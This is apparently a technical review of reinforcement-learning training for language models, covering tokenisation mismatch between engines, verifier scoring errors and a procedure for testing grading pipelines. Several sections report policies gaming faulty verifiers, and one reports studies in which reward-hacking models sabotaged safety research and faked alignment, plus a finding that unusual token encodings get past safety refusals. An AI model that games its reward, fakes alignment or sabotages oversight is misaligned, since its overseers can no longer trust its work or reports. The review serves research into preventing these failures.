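Most training systems use one engine to generate completions and another to compute gradients. Even when both have the same weights and receive the same token IDs, they may calculate different probabilities. Their code may add numbers in a different order, for example, and rounding then gives slightly different totals. For one token, the difference is

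δ = log π_train − log π_rollout

where π_train and π_rollout are the probabilities that the two engines assign to that token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of numerical mismatch by building a generation engine whose probabilities matched the trainer's bit for bit. With ordinary vLLM generation, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, the reward reached 0.753. Numerical mismatch can therefore damage training even if every token ID is correct.

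A common remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by π_train / π_rollout, usually with an upper limit. Suppose the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.25. The token appears in 20% of samples, but its weight of 1.25 makes it count as though it appeared in 25%, which matches the trainer's probability.

Both probabilities in this calculation must refer to the token that the policy sampled. If the policy sampled "H" and the trainer has "HAV", the ratio of their probabilities is not a valid weight. Using the generation engine's probability of "HAV" doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the engine samples "H" then "AVING" with probability 0.01, and "HAV" then "ING" with probability 0.03. If re-encoding always turns both pairs into the second, the trainer receives that pair with probability 0.04, which is neither of the recorded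 values.

A correction would need the total probability of every encoding that produces the text, which Geh and colleagues proved is hard to compute in general. Even with the right total, the gradient would be on the wrong token, because a weight can only scale the update for "HAV", not turn it into an update for "H". Dong and Qin study a simplified model with a separate probability table for each tokenisation. They prove that no weighting makes the two updates agree unless both are zero, except in special cases where certain probabilities are equal.

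Token-in, token-out preserves the token IDs, but the trainer's numerical calculations can still differ from those made during generation. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which ones the trainer uses. Miles can record the subnetworks chosen during generation and make the trainer use the same ones. For a sequence of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight subnetworks chosen per token in each layer, the record adds about 60 MB to each rollout.

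## How far re-encoding moves a training update

Storing the sampled token IDs takes engineering work, so a developer needs to know how much harm re-encoding the text does. Dong and Qin measured the simplest case, in which the text stays the same and only its division into tokens changes.

### One batch in two encodings

The experiment compared two updates computed from the same checkpoint and the same batch of 8 rollouts. The first used the tokens as the policy had sampled them. The second used the same text, but with selected tokens each split into two shorter ones, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The prompts, rewards and advantages were identical, so only the split tokens could make the updates differ.

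An update changes every trainable weight a little. Dong and Qin treat the list of changes, ΔW, as a vector and divide the distance between the two vectors by their average length:

c = ‖ΔW_sampled − ΔW_split‖ / (½ × (‖ΔW_sampled‖ + ‖ΔW_split‖))

The value is 0 for identical updates, √2 for updates of equal length at right angles, and 2 for opposite ones. To judge whether a given c is large, they also computed an update on a different batch from the same task:

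R = mean c between sampled and split / mean c between sampled and a different batch

R = 1 means that splitting the tokens moved the update as far as replacing all the data did.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one random token per rollout, about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. This is a demanding comparison because updates on different batches were far apart, with an average c of 1.160. For updates of equal length, that c corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees between the updates from two batches, and R = 0.556 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees between the updates from the two encodings.

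### What changes the size of the effect

R rose with the share of tokens split in all four models tested. It also depended on which tokens Dong and Qin split:

| Tokens split | R, optimiser's update | R, gradient alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, random | 0.475 | 0.344 |
| 10%, random | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| About a third, random | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| One per rollout, earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| One per rollout, random | 0.556 | 0.426 |
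| One per rollout, latest possible | 0.433 | 0.268 |

The last column gives R for the gradient alone, to check whether the optimiser, AdamW, creates the effect. AdamW's first step moves each weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so if a small edit changes a gradient from slightly positive to slightly negative, that weight moves a full step the other way. Without AdamW, R was lower for small edits, but the differences between the rows were larger.

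Splitting the earliest possible token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. An early split changes the context for more tokens, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the measured R didn't depend only on the share of tokens after the first split. The early tokens may also be different words from the late ones. In the Qwen models, each digit is a single token that can't be split, so the splits were in the text around the sum.

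These figures come from training LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Training every weight lowered R from 0.764 to 0.511, averaged over six split fractions. Changing the training objective made less difference. Across five objectives, c ranged from 0.883 to 0.972 with LoRA and from 0.697 to 0.870 with full training. The smallest values came from an objective that multiplies the advantage by the log-probability of the whole completion. GRPO's clipped objective gave 0.956 with LoRA and 0.870 with full training.

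Average R showed no clear trend with model size. Qwen3-1.7B had the highest average R at every split fraction, above both the 0.5B and 8B Qwen models, and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest. Because the experiment included only one Llama model, it can't separate the effect of Llama's vocabulary from the effects of its other differences.

### Errors that add up across batches

If re-encoding moved each update in an unrelated direction, much of the effect would cancel over many batches. Dong and Qin therefore took the difference between the sampled and split updates for each batch and measured how well these differences aligned:

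ρ = mean dot product for pairs of batches / mean squared length

ρ is about zero for unrelated directions. Splitting a third of the tokens gave a ρ of 0.145, and splitting only the earliest possible token in each rollout gave 0.160. Updates on different batches gave about 0.01. Splitting 3% of the tokens gave only 0.026, which is hard to distinguish from the variation in the control.

If D is the typical length of one difference, the sum of N differences has a squared length of

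N × D² × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For 100 batches and ρ = 0.145, the sum is about 39 times as long as one difference, compared with 10 times if ρ were zero. This calculation applies only to batches at one checkpoint. The alignment also appeared at later checkpoints, with ρ at 0.096 and 0.092, but Dong and Qin didn't measure whether its direction stayed the same.

The addition task may also exaggerate the alignment. Its prompt specified a reply of the form "The answer is N", so the earliest splittable token was probably the same word in most rollouts. Splitting that word every time would push the weights in a similar direction, whereas ordinary reasoning has more varied openings.

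Larger batches could raise R, because averaging over more rollouts reduces the random differences between batches but doesn't remove a shared effect of re-encoding. Dong and Qin predict that R would double at about 158 rollouts per batch with the earliest token split, or about 652 with one random token split. They haven't tested this.

### Why no weighting makes the updates agree

A trainer might try to correct the update by giving each token a different weight. A two-letter example shows why this fails in Dong and Qin's simplified model, where each tokenisation has its own table of probabilities. Suppose every completion is two letters long, each letter is a or b, and the policy samples ab. The starting probabilities are:

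| String | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A coarse tokenisation uses one token for each whole string, so all four strings are in one row of its table. Each entry has a score, and softmax turns the scores in a row into probabilities. A gradient step with weight λ raises the sampled entry's score by λ × (1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers every other entry's score by λ times that entry's probability. With λ = 1, the score of ba falls by 0.2 and that of bb by 0.1, so the ratio of their probabilities falls from 2 to 2 × e^(−0.1), or about 1.81.

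A fine tokenisation uses one token per letter. Its table has a row for the first letter, a row for the letter after a, and a row for the letter after b. A training step on the sample ab updates only the first-letter row and the row after a. The ratio of ba's probability to bb's depends only on the row after b, so it stays at 2.

No choice of weights changes this. The fine table keeps the ratio at 2 whatever its weights are, so the coarse table can match it only with λ = 0, which leaves the coarse probabilities unchanged. The fine probabilities must then stay unchanged too, which requires both fine weights to be zero. A non-zero weight in the first-letter row would change the share of strings starting with a, and one in the row after a would change the balance between aa and ab.

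The proof doesn't depend on how the trainer calculates the weights, so it covers importance sampling, length normalisation and clipping. It has an exception when ba and bb are equally probable, because the coarse step then doesn't change their ratio and suitable non-zero weights can make the two tables agree. But if a rule must work for all starting probabilities and its weights vary continuously with them, the weights must be zero in this case too.

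The result doesn't carry over directly to a neural network. An update can leave a row of a table untouched, but a network computes every probability from the same weights, so a step on ab also changes what it predicts after b. The proof also gives each encoding its own table, while a single network assigns probabilities to both. Shared weights might narrow the gap between the updates or widen it.

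For a network, all five objectives left a large difference between the updates. This doesn't rule out a better correction, because none of the five tried to account for the change of tokens. Each calculated its token probabilities on whichever encoding it was given.

### How often re-encoding changes anything

The split fractions in these experiments were much higher than ordinary re-encoding produces. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 rollouts from each model in three settings, decoded them and encoded them again. The table gives the share of rollouts in which at least one token changed:

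| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Of the 219 affected rollouts, 189 came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Affected rollouts had 2.6 changed tokens on average, so at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. The smallest split fraction in the update experiments was 3%, more than 35 times as high.

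Real re-encoding also mostly merged tokens, whereas Dong and Qin's main test split them. Of 274 changed stretches of text, 201 merged tokens that the policy had sampled separately, 65 moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens, and 8 split a token. Dong and Qin tried to test merging too, but found so few places to merge that they could change only about 0.05% of tokens. In the batches with a merge, the effect per changed token was of the same order of magnitude as for splitting.

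The audit may understate the problem for other training runs. The sampler drew each token only from the most probable ones that together held 95% of the probability, which excludes many unusual splits. The tasks were also in English, while Geh and colleagues found most non-canonical sequences in code and other languages. The GSM8K completions had at most 200 tokens, whereas a 10,000-token rollout at the highest rate in the table would contain at least one change more than 90% of the time, with less than 0.1% of its tokens changed.

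The audit also leaves out the changes that chat templates and tool-call parsers make to the text itself. These changes were common in the constructed tests from the previous section, partly because Dong and Qin rewrote the tool calls with sorted keys or different spacing, which almost guarantees a change.

According to LMSYS, the checker in Miles ignores different encodings of the same text as harmless, but treats any change to the text of a prompt or tool result as a bug. This test is reasonable in Miles because the trainer uses the stored token IDs, but it would be wrong for a trainer that re-encodes the text.

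### Accuracy after training

Dong and Qin also tested whether the altered updates lead to a worse model. They trained 18 pairs of Qwen2.5-0.5B models on GSM8K, using the same fixed rollouts in the same order for both models in a pair. One model trained on the sampled tokens and the other on a version with 10% of the tokens split.

The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that splitting lowers average accuracy. Given the spread of the results, reliably detecting a true difference of 1.6 points would take roughly 90 pairs.

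Before the experiment, Dong and Qin registered a plan to exclude any pair in which the model trained on sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy. Excluding the two pairs that met this criterion raised the average difference to 2.9 points and moved the interval to 1.0–4.6, which excludes zero.

The rule is biased because it depends on only one model in each pair. Suppose the model trained on sampled tokens collapses to 5% by chance while its partner reaches 25%. The rule removes this pair and its difference of −20 points. If the partner collapses instead, the rule keeps the pair and its difference of +20. In both pairs it removed, split tokens did better, by about 9 points on average. Dong and Qin therefore report the result for all 18 pairs first, although this departs from their plan.

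Even the result for all pairs is little evidence about normal re-encoding, since 10% is 125 times the highest share of changed tokens in the audit. Dong and Qin also report 112 earlier pairs on several tasks, which they had not planned as a comparison. The sampled tokens did better in 82 of these, but most of the 112 pairs had a high split fraction. In the only group with less than 5% of tokens split, the sampled tokens did better in 16 of 30 pairs, which is about what chance would give.

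Neither model in a pair generated new rollouts during training. In an ordinary run, a change in the policy affects the next batch of rollouts, and this feedback could amplify or correct a small error.

### How well models read unusual encodings

Research on non-canonical prompts gives some reason to expect limited harm. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models are generally more robust to them. Performance falls as the encoding gets further from the canonical one, but splitting text into characters improved string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%.

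*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) found that this tolerance partly emerges during training, even though tokenisers normally supply only canonical sequences. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that it also varies by language.

That multilingual study draws random encodings uniformly from all possible ones, which is a much harsher test than ordinary re-encoding. If a vocabulary contains "The", "Th", "he" and the single letters, the word "The" has four encodings, so a uniform draw returns the canonical one only a quarter of the time. Over a whole prompt, nearly every word would have an unusual split. Re-encoding only replaces a few unusual splits with canonical tokens.

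For multi-turn training, these results suggest that a policy will usually understand an earlier turn after the server has re-encoded it. Base models may be less reliable. Zheng and colleagues found that base models treat unusual splits as misspellings and imitate them until their output becomes nonsense, while models with further training keep writing fluently. Safety training can also fail when the encoding is unusual. Dong and Qin cite a 2025 study by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck in which models refused unsafe requests in the canonical encoding but answered them in an unusual one.

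### Evidence from multi-turn training

The effects reported in training systems are much worse than Dong and Qin's experiments would predict. *AT²PO* reports that Tree-GRPO, an earlier search agent, was repeatedly unstable when reproduced from its public code with Qwen3 models, and that training often collapsed completely very early. The code joined the policy's text and the search results into one string and re-encoded it before the update. Training stayed stable after a switch to stored token IDs.

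By this description, the text didn't change, so this case isolates the effect of re-encoding better than a pipeline that also rewrites tool calls would. But joining the text can merge tokens where the policy's output meets a search result. If the number of tokens changes, the loss mask may also be misaligned, and the trainer would then reinforce search results or skip the policy's own words. This bug could cause a collapse even if the changed tokens did little harm.

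The Chinese version of the *agent loop* documentation for verl, a training framework, says that applying the chat template to the final conversation kept PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, from converging even in single-turn training without tools. It describes this as recent experience that is still open to discussion. Its explanation includes parsers that remove a tool call from the message text, so the finding involves changes to the text as well as to its encoding.

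*GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open model, calls token-in, token-out "critical" for asynchronous training, in which generation and updates run at the same time. One reason is speed, since workers can send pieces of a rollout to the trainer immediately instead of waiting for the trainer to re-encode the text. Storing token IDs may therefore be worthwhile even if re-encoding has no measurable effect on accuracy.

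A small share of changed tokens is also weak evidence that re-encoding is safe. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), training collapses often began when the generation engine and the trainer gave very different probabilities to a few tokens, or even one. The engine could give a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01, even though the average difference for the other tokens in the sequence was about 0.001. These were numerical mismatches for the same token IDs, but re-encoding can also replace a sampled token with one that has a very different probability, and an average over all tokens would hide the difference.

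Re-encoding can affect training even when every update uses the correct IDs. In Agent Lightning v1.0, a changed token in the history can split one rollout into several training samples. If the trainer averages the loss over samples, a rollout with three samples gets three times the weight of a rollout with one. In tests on a coding agent, He and colleagues compared ways of handling split rollouts. Validation reward was 35.0% when they calculated advantages over samples and averaged the loss over all tokens. Calculating advantages over rollouts instead gave 33.1%, and also giving each rollout equal weight in the loss gave 38.2%. Re-encoding causes only some of the splits, so it accounts for only part of this effect.

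To measure the practical effect on training, a developer could train the same multi-turn agent in three ways: storing the sampled IDs, re-encoding the unchanged text, and re-encoding the text after passing the history through the usual parser and template. All three runs should generate new rollouts as the agent learns, use correct loss masks and give each rollout the same weight. A performance gap between the first two runs would show the effect of re-encoding alone, and any further drop in performance in the third would come from changes to the text.

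Each version would need many runs. When Dong and Qin trained pairs of models on identical tokens, changing only the batch order, the difference in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. A first step that needs less compute would be to calculate R on real multi-turn rollouts, using the tokens that the pipeline actually changes and a normal batch size. This requires only a few updates from one checkpoint, but nobody has yet shown that a high R predicts a worse model.

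## What policies learn from scoring errors

A trainer that keeps the sampled token IDs updates the right tokens, but it still reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. A scoring error becomes an incentive under two conditions. First, the policy must already produce the wrongly rewarded feature sometimes, because training can only reinforce completions that the policy has sampled. Second, completions with the feature must score above their group's average to get a positive advantage.

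Suppose a verifier accepts every answer written in Welsh. The fault doesn't affect a policy that never writes Welsh. If every completion in a group is in Welsh, all of them get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. The fault changes the policy only when a group contains both Welsh and non-Welsh completions.

### Random errors and the J model

Random errors give the policy no feature to learn. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves in this case. A correct completion earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

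J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The average difference in advantage between correct and wrong completions is J divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. For example, if a policy is right half the time and the verifier has a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, J is 0.7 and σ is about 0.50. The difference is then 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier.

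If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks during training. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if it is negative, the share of wrong answers grows. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial scoring errors, and accuracy on separate validation problems rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. Their analysis also assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds at the start, since a solution with zero probability never appears in a sampled group.

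Rad and colleagues conclude that random scoring errors change the speed of learning but not its final result, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the steps needed. However, their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. The share of wrong answers after t steps eventually falls as 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if false negatives occur at any constant rate above zero. Reducing that share by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many.

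J also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. When J = 0.3 and a policy gets 80% of its answers wrong, the average difference in advantage is 0.63 with 60% false positives and 10% false negatives, and 0.82 with the two rates swapped. This agrees with an experimental result that Gupta and Joshi take from the same paper. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. On problems that the policy usually solves, the formula instead gives a larger difference when false positives are more common.

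Other results don't match what J predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Real runs also have a fixed budget, and many penalise distance from a reference model, so a delay in learning can become a permanent loss.

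The larger problem is that the model treats error rates as constants, while a policy can change the rate of a systematic error.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested this by introducing faults into a perfect verifier. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133, and box the result. A generator supplied new problems at every step, so the policy could not memorise answers. Because a program can compute the exact answer, the researchers could track the oracle reward alongside the training reward.

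The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each training step used 64 problems with four rollouts each, for 500 steps. The algorithm was *DAPO*'s variant of GRPO, and Dr. GRPO and a third algorithm gave similar results. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
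| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the output contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the output lacks `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
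| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The token `\[` opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, and both models often used it. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing it, the policies first learned to avoid it and then improved almost as much as with a perfect verifier. OLMo did worse when the verifier required the token, and worse still with 50% random false negatives. So 500 steps may not be enough to make up for the delay that scoring errors cause.

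Accepting near misses stalled training. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the rollouts in most groups had equal rewards and gave the policy little to learn from. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, such as those that were too high, worked worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but its errors pushed the policy consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

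The policy learned different behaviour from the two keywords. With "Certainly", it began its answer with the word and then reasoned mostly as before. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program followed by an invented output. One completion gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer was 79.637.

J cannot explain this collapse. The keyword verifiers never reject a correct answer, so J is 1 minus the false positive rate and cannot fall below zero. Under the random-error model, accuracy should therefore rise more slowly or not at all, but it fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

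When the scoring errors are false negatives, a completion must be correct and also avoid a certain feature to earn the reward, so the policy is still rewarded only for getting the sum right. When they are false positives, a completion earns the reward if it is correct or has a certain feature, so the policy can produce the feature instead of doing the arithmetic.

The stalled runs may have learned less than the table suggests. Sampling the untrained Qwen model at a lower temperature, which favours its more probable tokens, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. The 64.3% reached with "Certainly" is only 11 points higher, so much of the gain may come from concentrating probability on answers the model could already produce.

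The effect of a scoring error also depends on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. But accepting near misses did more damage, because this model could already get close to the right answer. Accuracy collapsed at every tolerance they tried except 0.0001, where it stayed flat.

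That is the hjkim00 grader's relative tolerance. For an answer of 1,043.9201, it accepts anything within about 0.1.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword stalled training and another destroyed it, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t. They calculate each output's advantage from the error-free verifier and average it over the outputs that contain t:

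C(t) = mean true advantage of the outputs that contain t

A positive value means that outputs with the feature are correct more often than the rest of their group. For example, suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct, three contain "Certainly" and three others contain "python". The last two columns show the advantages from verifiers that also accept any output with the given keyword:

| Rollouts | Keyword | True advantage | If "Certainly" passes | If "python" passes |
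|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | Certainly | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 1 wrong | Certainly | −1.00 | +0.77 | −1.73 |
| 1 correct | python | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | python | −1.00 | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| 1 correct | None | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 1 wrong | None | −1.00 | −1.29 | −1.73 |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33, and that of "python" is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. Each faulty verifier gives a positive advantage to every output with its keyword. If nothing else changes, the policy's accuracy rises from one half to two thirds if it moves entirely to "Certainly" outputs, and falls to one third if it moves entirely to "python" outputs. In both cases, all outputs then earn the same reward, so learning stops.

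The example shows only the direction of the change, because it assumes the share of correct answers among outputs with the keyword stays fixed. In the actual "python" runs, that share fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs. They trained a separate policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

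| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The first two phrases appear in ordinary worked solutions, so the policy used them more and still solved many of the sums. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

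"Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common, and training was close to normal. At their initial frequencies, "let me verify" would appear in about 22% of groups of four and "reason step by" in 42%. The policy trained with "let me verify" probably learned to add correctly before the phrase could spread.

How reliably the verifier gives the false reward also matters. When it accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the keyword at all. This may be because an output with the keyword and a wrong answer then earns 0.5 on average, while a policy that has learned the sums can earn more than 0.8.

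Some features that the verifier wrongly rewards are also hard for a policy to learn to produce. When the verifier accepted any output within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training.

### Harmless habits and exploits

A policy can adapt to a verifier without learning anything harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that in Chen and colleagues' xVerify experiments, policies added `\boxed{}` so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. Math-Verify parses LaTeX only inside delimiters, so the box makes a correct answer readable but doesn't make a wrong one pass. This formatting habit is harmless if users don't mind the box.

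In another of Egashira and colleagues' planted tests, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and improved at arithmetic after a delay. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which exploited a fault in the language detector and stopped it from classifying the text as English. Both policies still had to solve the problem, but these habits would be unwanted in a product for English speakers.

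If no workaround exists, false negatives remove the signal. For example, a verifier that rejects every geometry answer gives all geometry groups a reward of zero, so the policy learns no geometry from them.

An exploit raises the training reward without requiring a correct answer. Nobody planted the one in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which accepted single symbols and gibberish. Gupta and Joshi describe other unplanted exploits. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a model judge that tended to accept generic opening phrases, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs ended up being the same short opener with no solution. Li, Wu and Liu trained ten policies on MATH against a judge that answered only yes or no. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the habit was established within about 170 steps.

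A policy can easily find both exploits. Producing an empty answer or a bare opener requires no mathematics, and a policy that sometimes stops early will produce one by accident. If the other completions in the group are wrong, the exploiting completion gets a large positive advantage. The policy can then reuse the same output on every problem.

A larger judge doesn't reliably reject fake answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the fakes on average, but Huang and colleagues found that the same model accepted at most 1.3% of theirs. The two groups used different fakes, so a low acceptance rate on one set is poor evidence that a judge will reject fakes in general.

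Fine-tuning the judge on known fakes helps more. In Li, Wu and Liu's experiments, it reduced the average number of false positives in training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Rule-based verifiers can have similar gaps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right direction for each train, so a policy could pass by listing each train's direction without finding a rule. In controlled training, policies rewarded by this verifier learned to write such lists. A stricter verifier also tested the answer on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle, where a true rule still works but a list fails. Policies trained with it did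 not learn the shortcut.

Occasionally using a correct verifier can make an exploit harmless. When Egashira and colleagues used the error-free verifier at every tenth step, runs that had stalled made slow progress instead. The policy usually kept the rewarded feature but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every output the same reward, so only the steps with the correct verifier produced differences in reward. A collapsing run needed the correct verifier at every second step.

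### Leaky tests that did little harm

Experiments with planted keywords might exaggerate the effect of ordinary software faults. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) tested faults that already existed in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests, but MBPP+, an extended collection, adds about 105 tests per task and catches many of them.

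Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks in ten otherwise identical runs, five using the original tests as the reward and five using the additional tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the policies performed almost equally well on 292 other tasks. On those tasks, policies trained with the additional tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). For this model after 400 steps, the experiment rules out a 1.5-point loss from training with the original tests, but a smaller loss is possible.

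Some of the leaked reward went to wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found real bugs in 47.57% of them, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the additional tests or time limits. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program had failed the additional tests, so those programs received all of the positive advantage.

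Even so, the policy didn't learn to write more of these wrong programs. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Samples from the untrained models already contained most of the same wrong outputs, and the share of such programs on each task before training predicted the share during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the task that leaked the most reward over time, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different from one another. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the model already made, and that the model didn't learn new ones from them.

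The two conditions for an incentive help to explain this. The policy did produce wrong programs that passed, but they usually earned no more than correct programs in the same group. They also had little in common across tasks, so the policy had less of a general habit to learn. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass one task's tests and fail another's, whereas "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem.

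The share of wrongly rewarded programs also did not grow in two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families. It did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps either, although the test for Llama would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. For Qwen, training with the original tests seemed to do slightly more harm on new tasks whose own tests were leaky, but the DeepSeek model showed the opposite. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may find exploits that these could not.

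Zhang's result makes a leaky test suite look less dangerous than a judge with a universal weakness, at least for small models and short runs. The training reward is still untrustworthy, because a developer who watched only that number would have seen an improvement of more than eight points that didn't exist.

### Whether exploits spread to other behaviour

A policy that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. The main evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in tests unrelated to coding. It sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases and pretended to be aligned in half of its responses to one kind of test.

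Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, but this did not consistently spread to other behaviour. After learning about the exploits from synthetic documents instead, one 7-billion-parameter model had an average misalignment score of 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of cases in one test. The larger model from the same family scored about 6%.

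The documents may account for some of this. Golechha and colleagues found that training on them, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in two of the four models. In a setting that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

In later work at Anthropic, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a model in ways that rewarded cheating. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent security incidents. Anthropic has said it is renewing its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

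These studies do not show that parser faults have the same effect. Their exploits are recognisable as cheating, such as changing a configuration file so that the tests report success. A policy that boxes its answer, avoids a trailing full stop or writes a buggy program that happens to pass is not recognisably cheating. Zhang makes a similar argument about leaky tests but did not test it. Empty answers that fool a judge are a less clear case, and the studies here did not examine whether that habit spreads either.

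Ordinary verifier errors can still damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.2-3B with uncorrected errors reduced its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

Exploits can also pass from one model to another through training data. In a study that Gupta and Joshi also review, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A developer who trains a model on another model's highly rewarded completions should therefore check them with a better verifier than the one that rewarded them.

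## Testing the scoring path before and during training

Most of the faults described so far show up in tests that need no training run. The procedure below starts with tests that don't need a model, because the faults they catch would distort the results of later tests.

### Reference answers against themselves

The developer puts each reference answer into a completion that a perfect policy might write, such as "The answer is `\boxed{72}`.", and runs it through extraction, normalisation, comparison and reward. Every completion should earn the full reward. Comparing two bare copies of the reference answer tests little of this path, because many graders check for identical text first and accept a match without parsing it.

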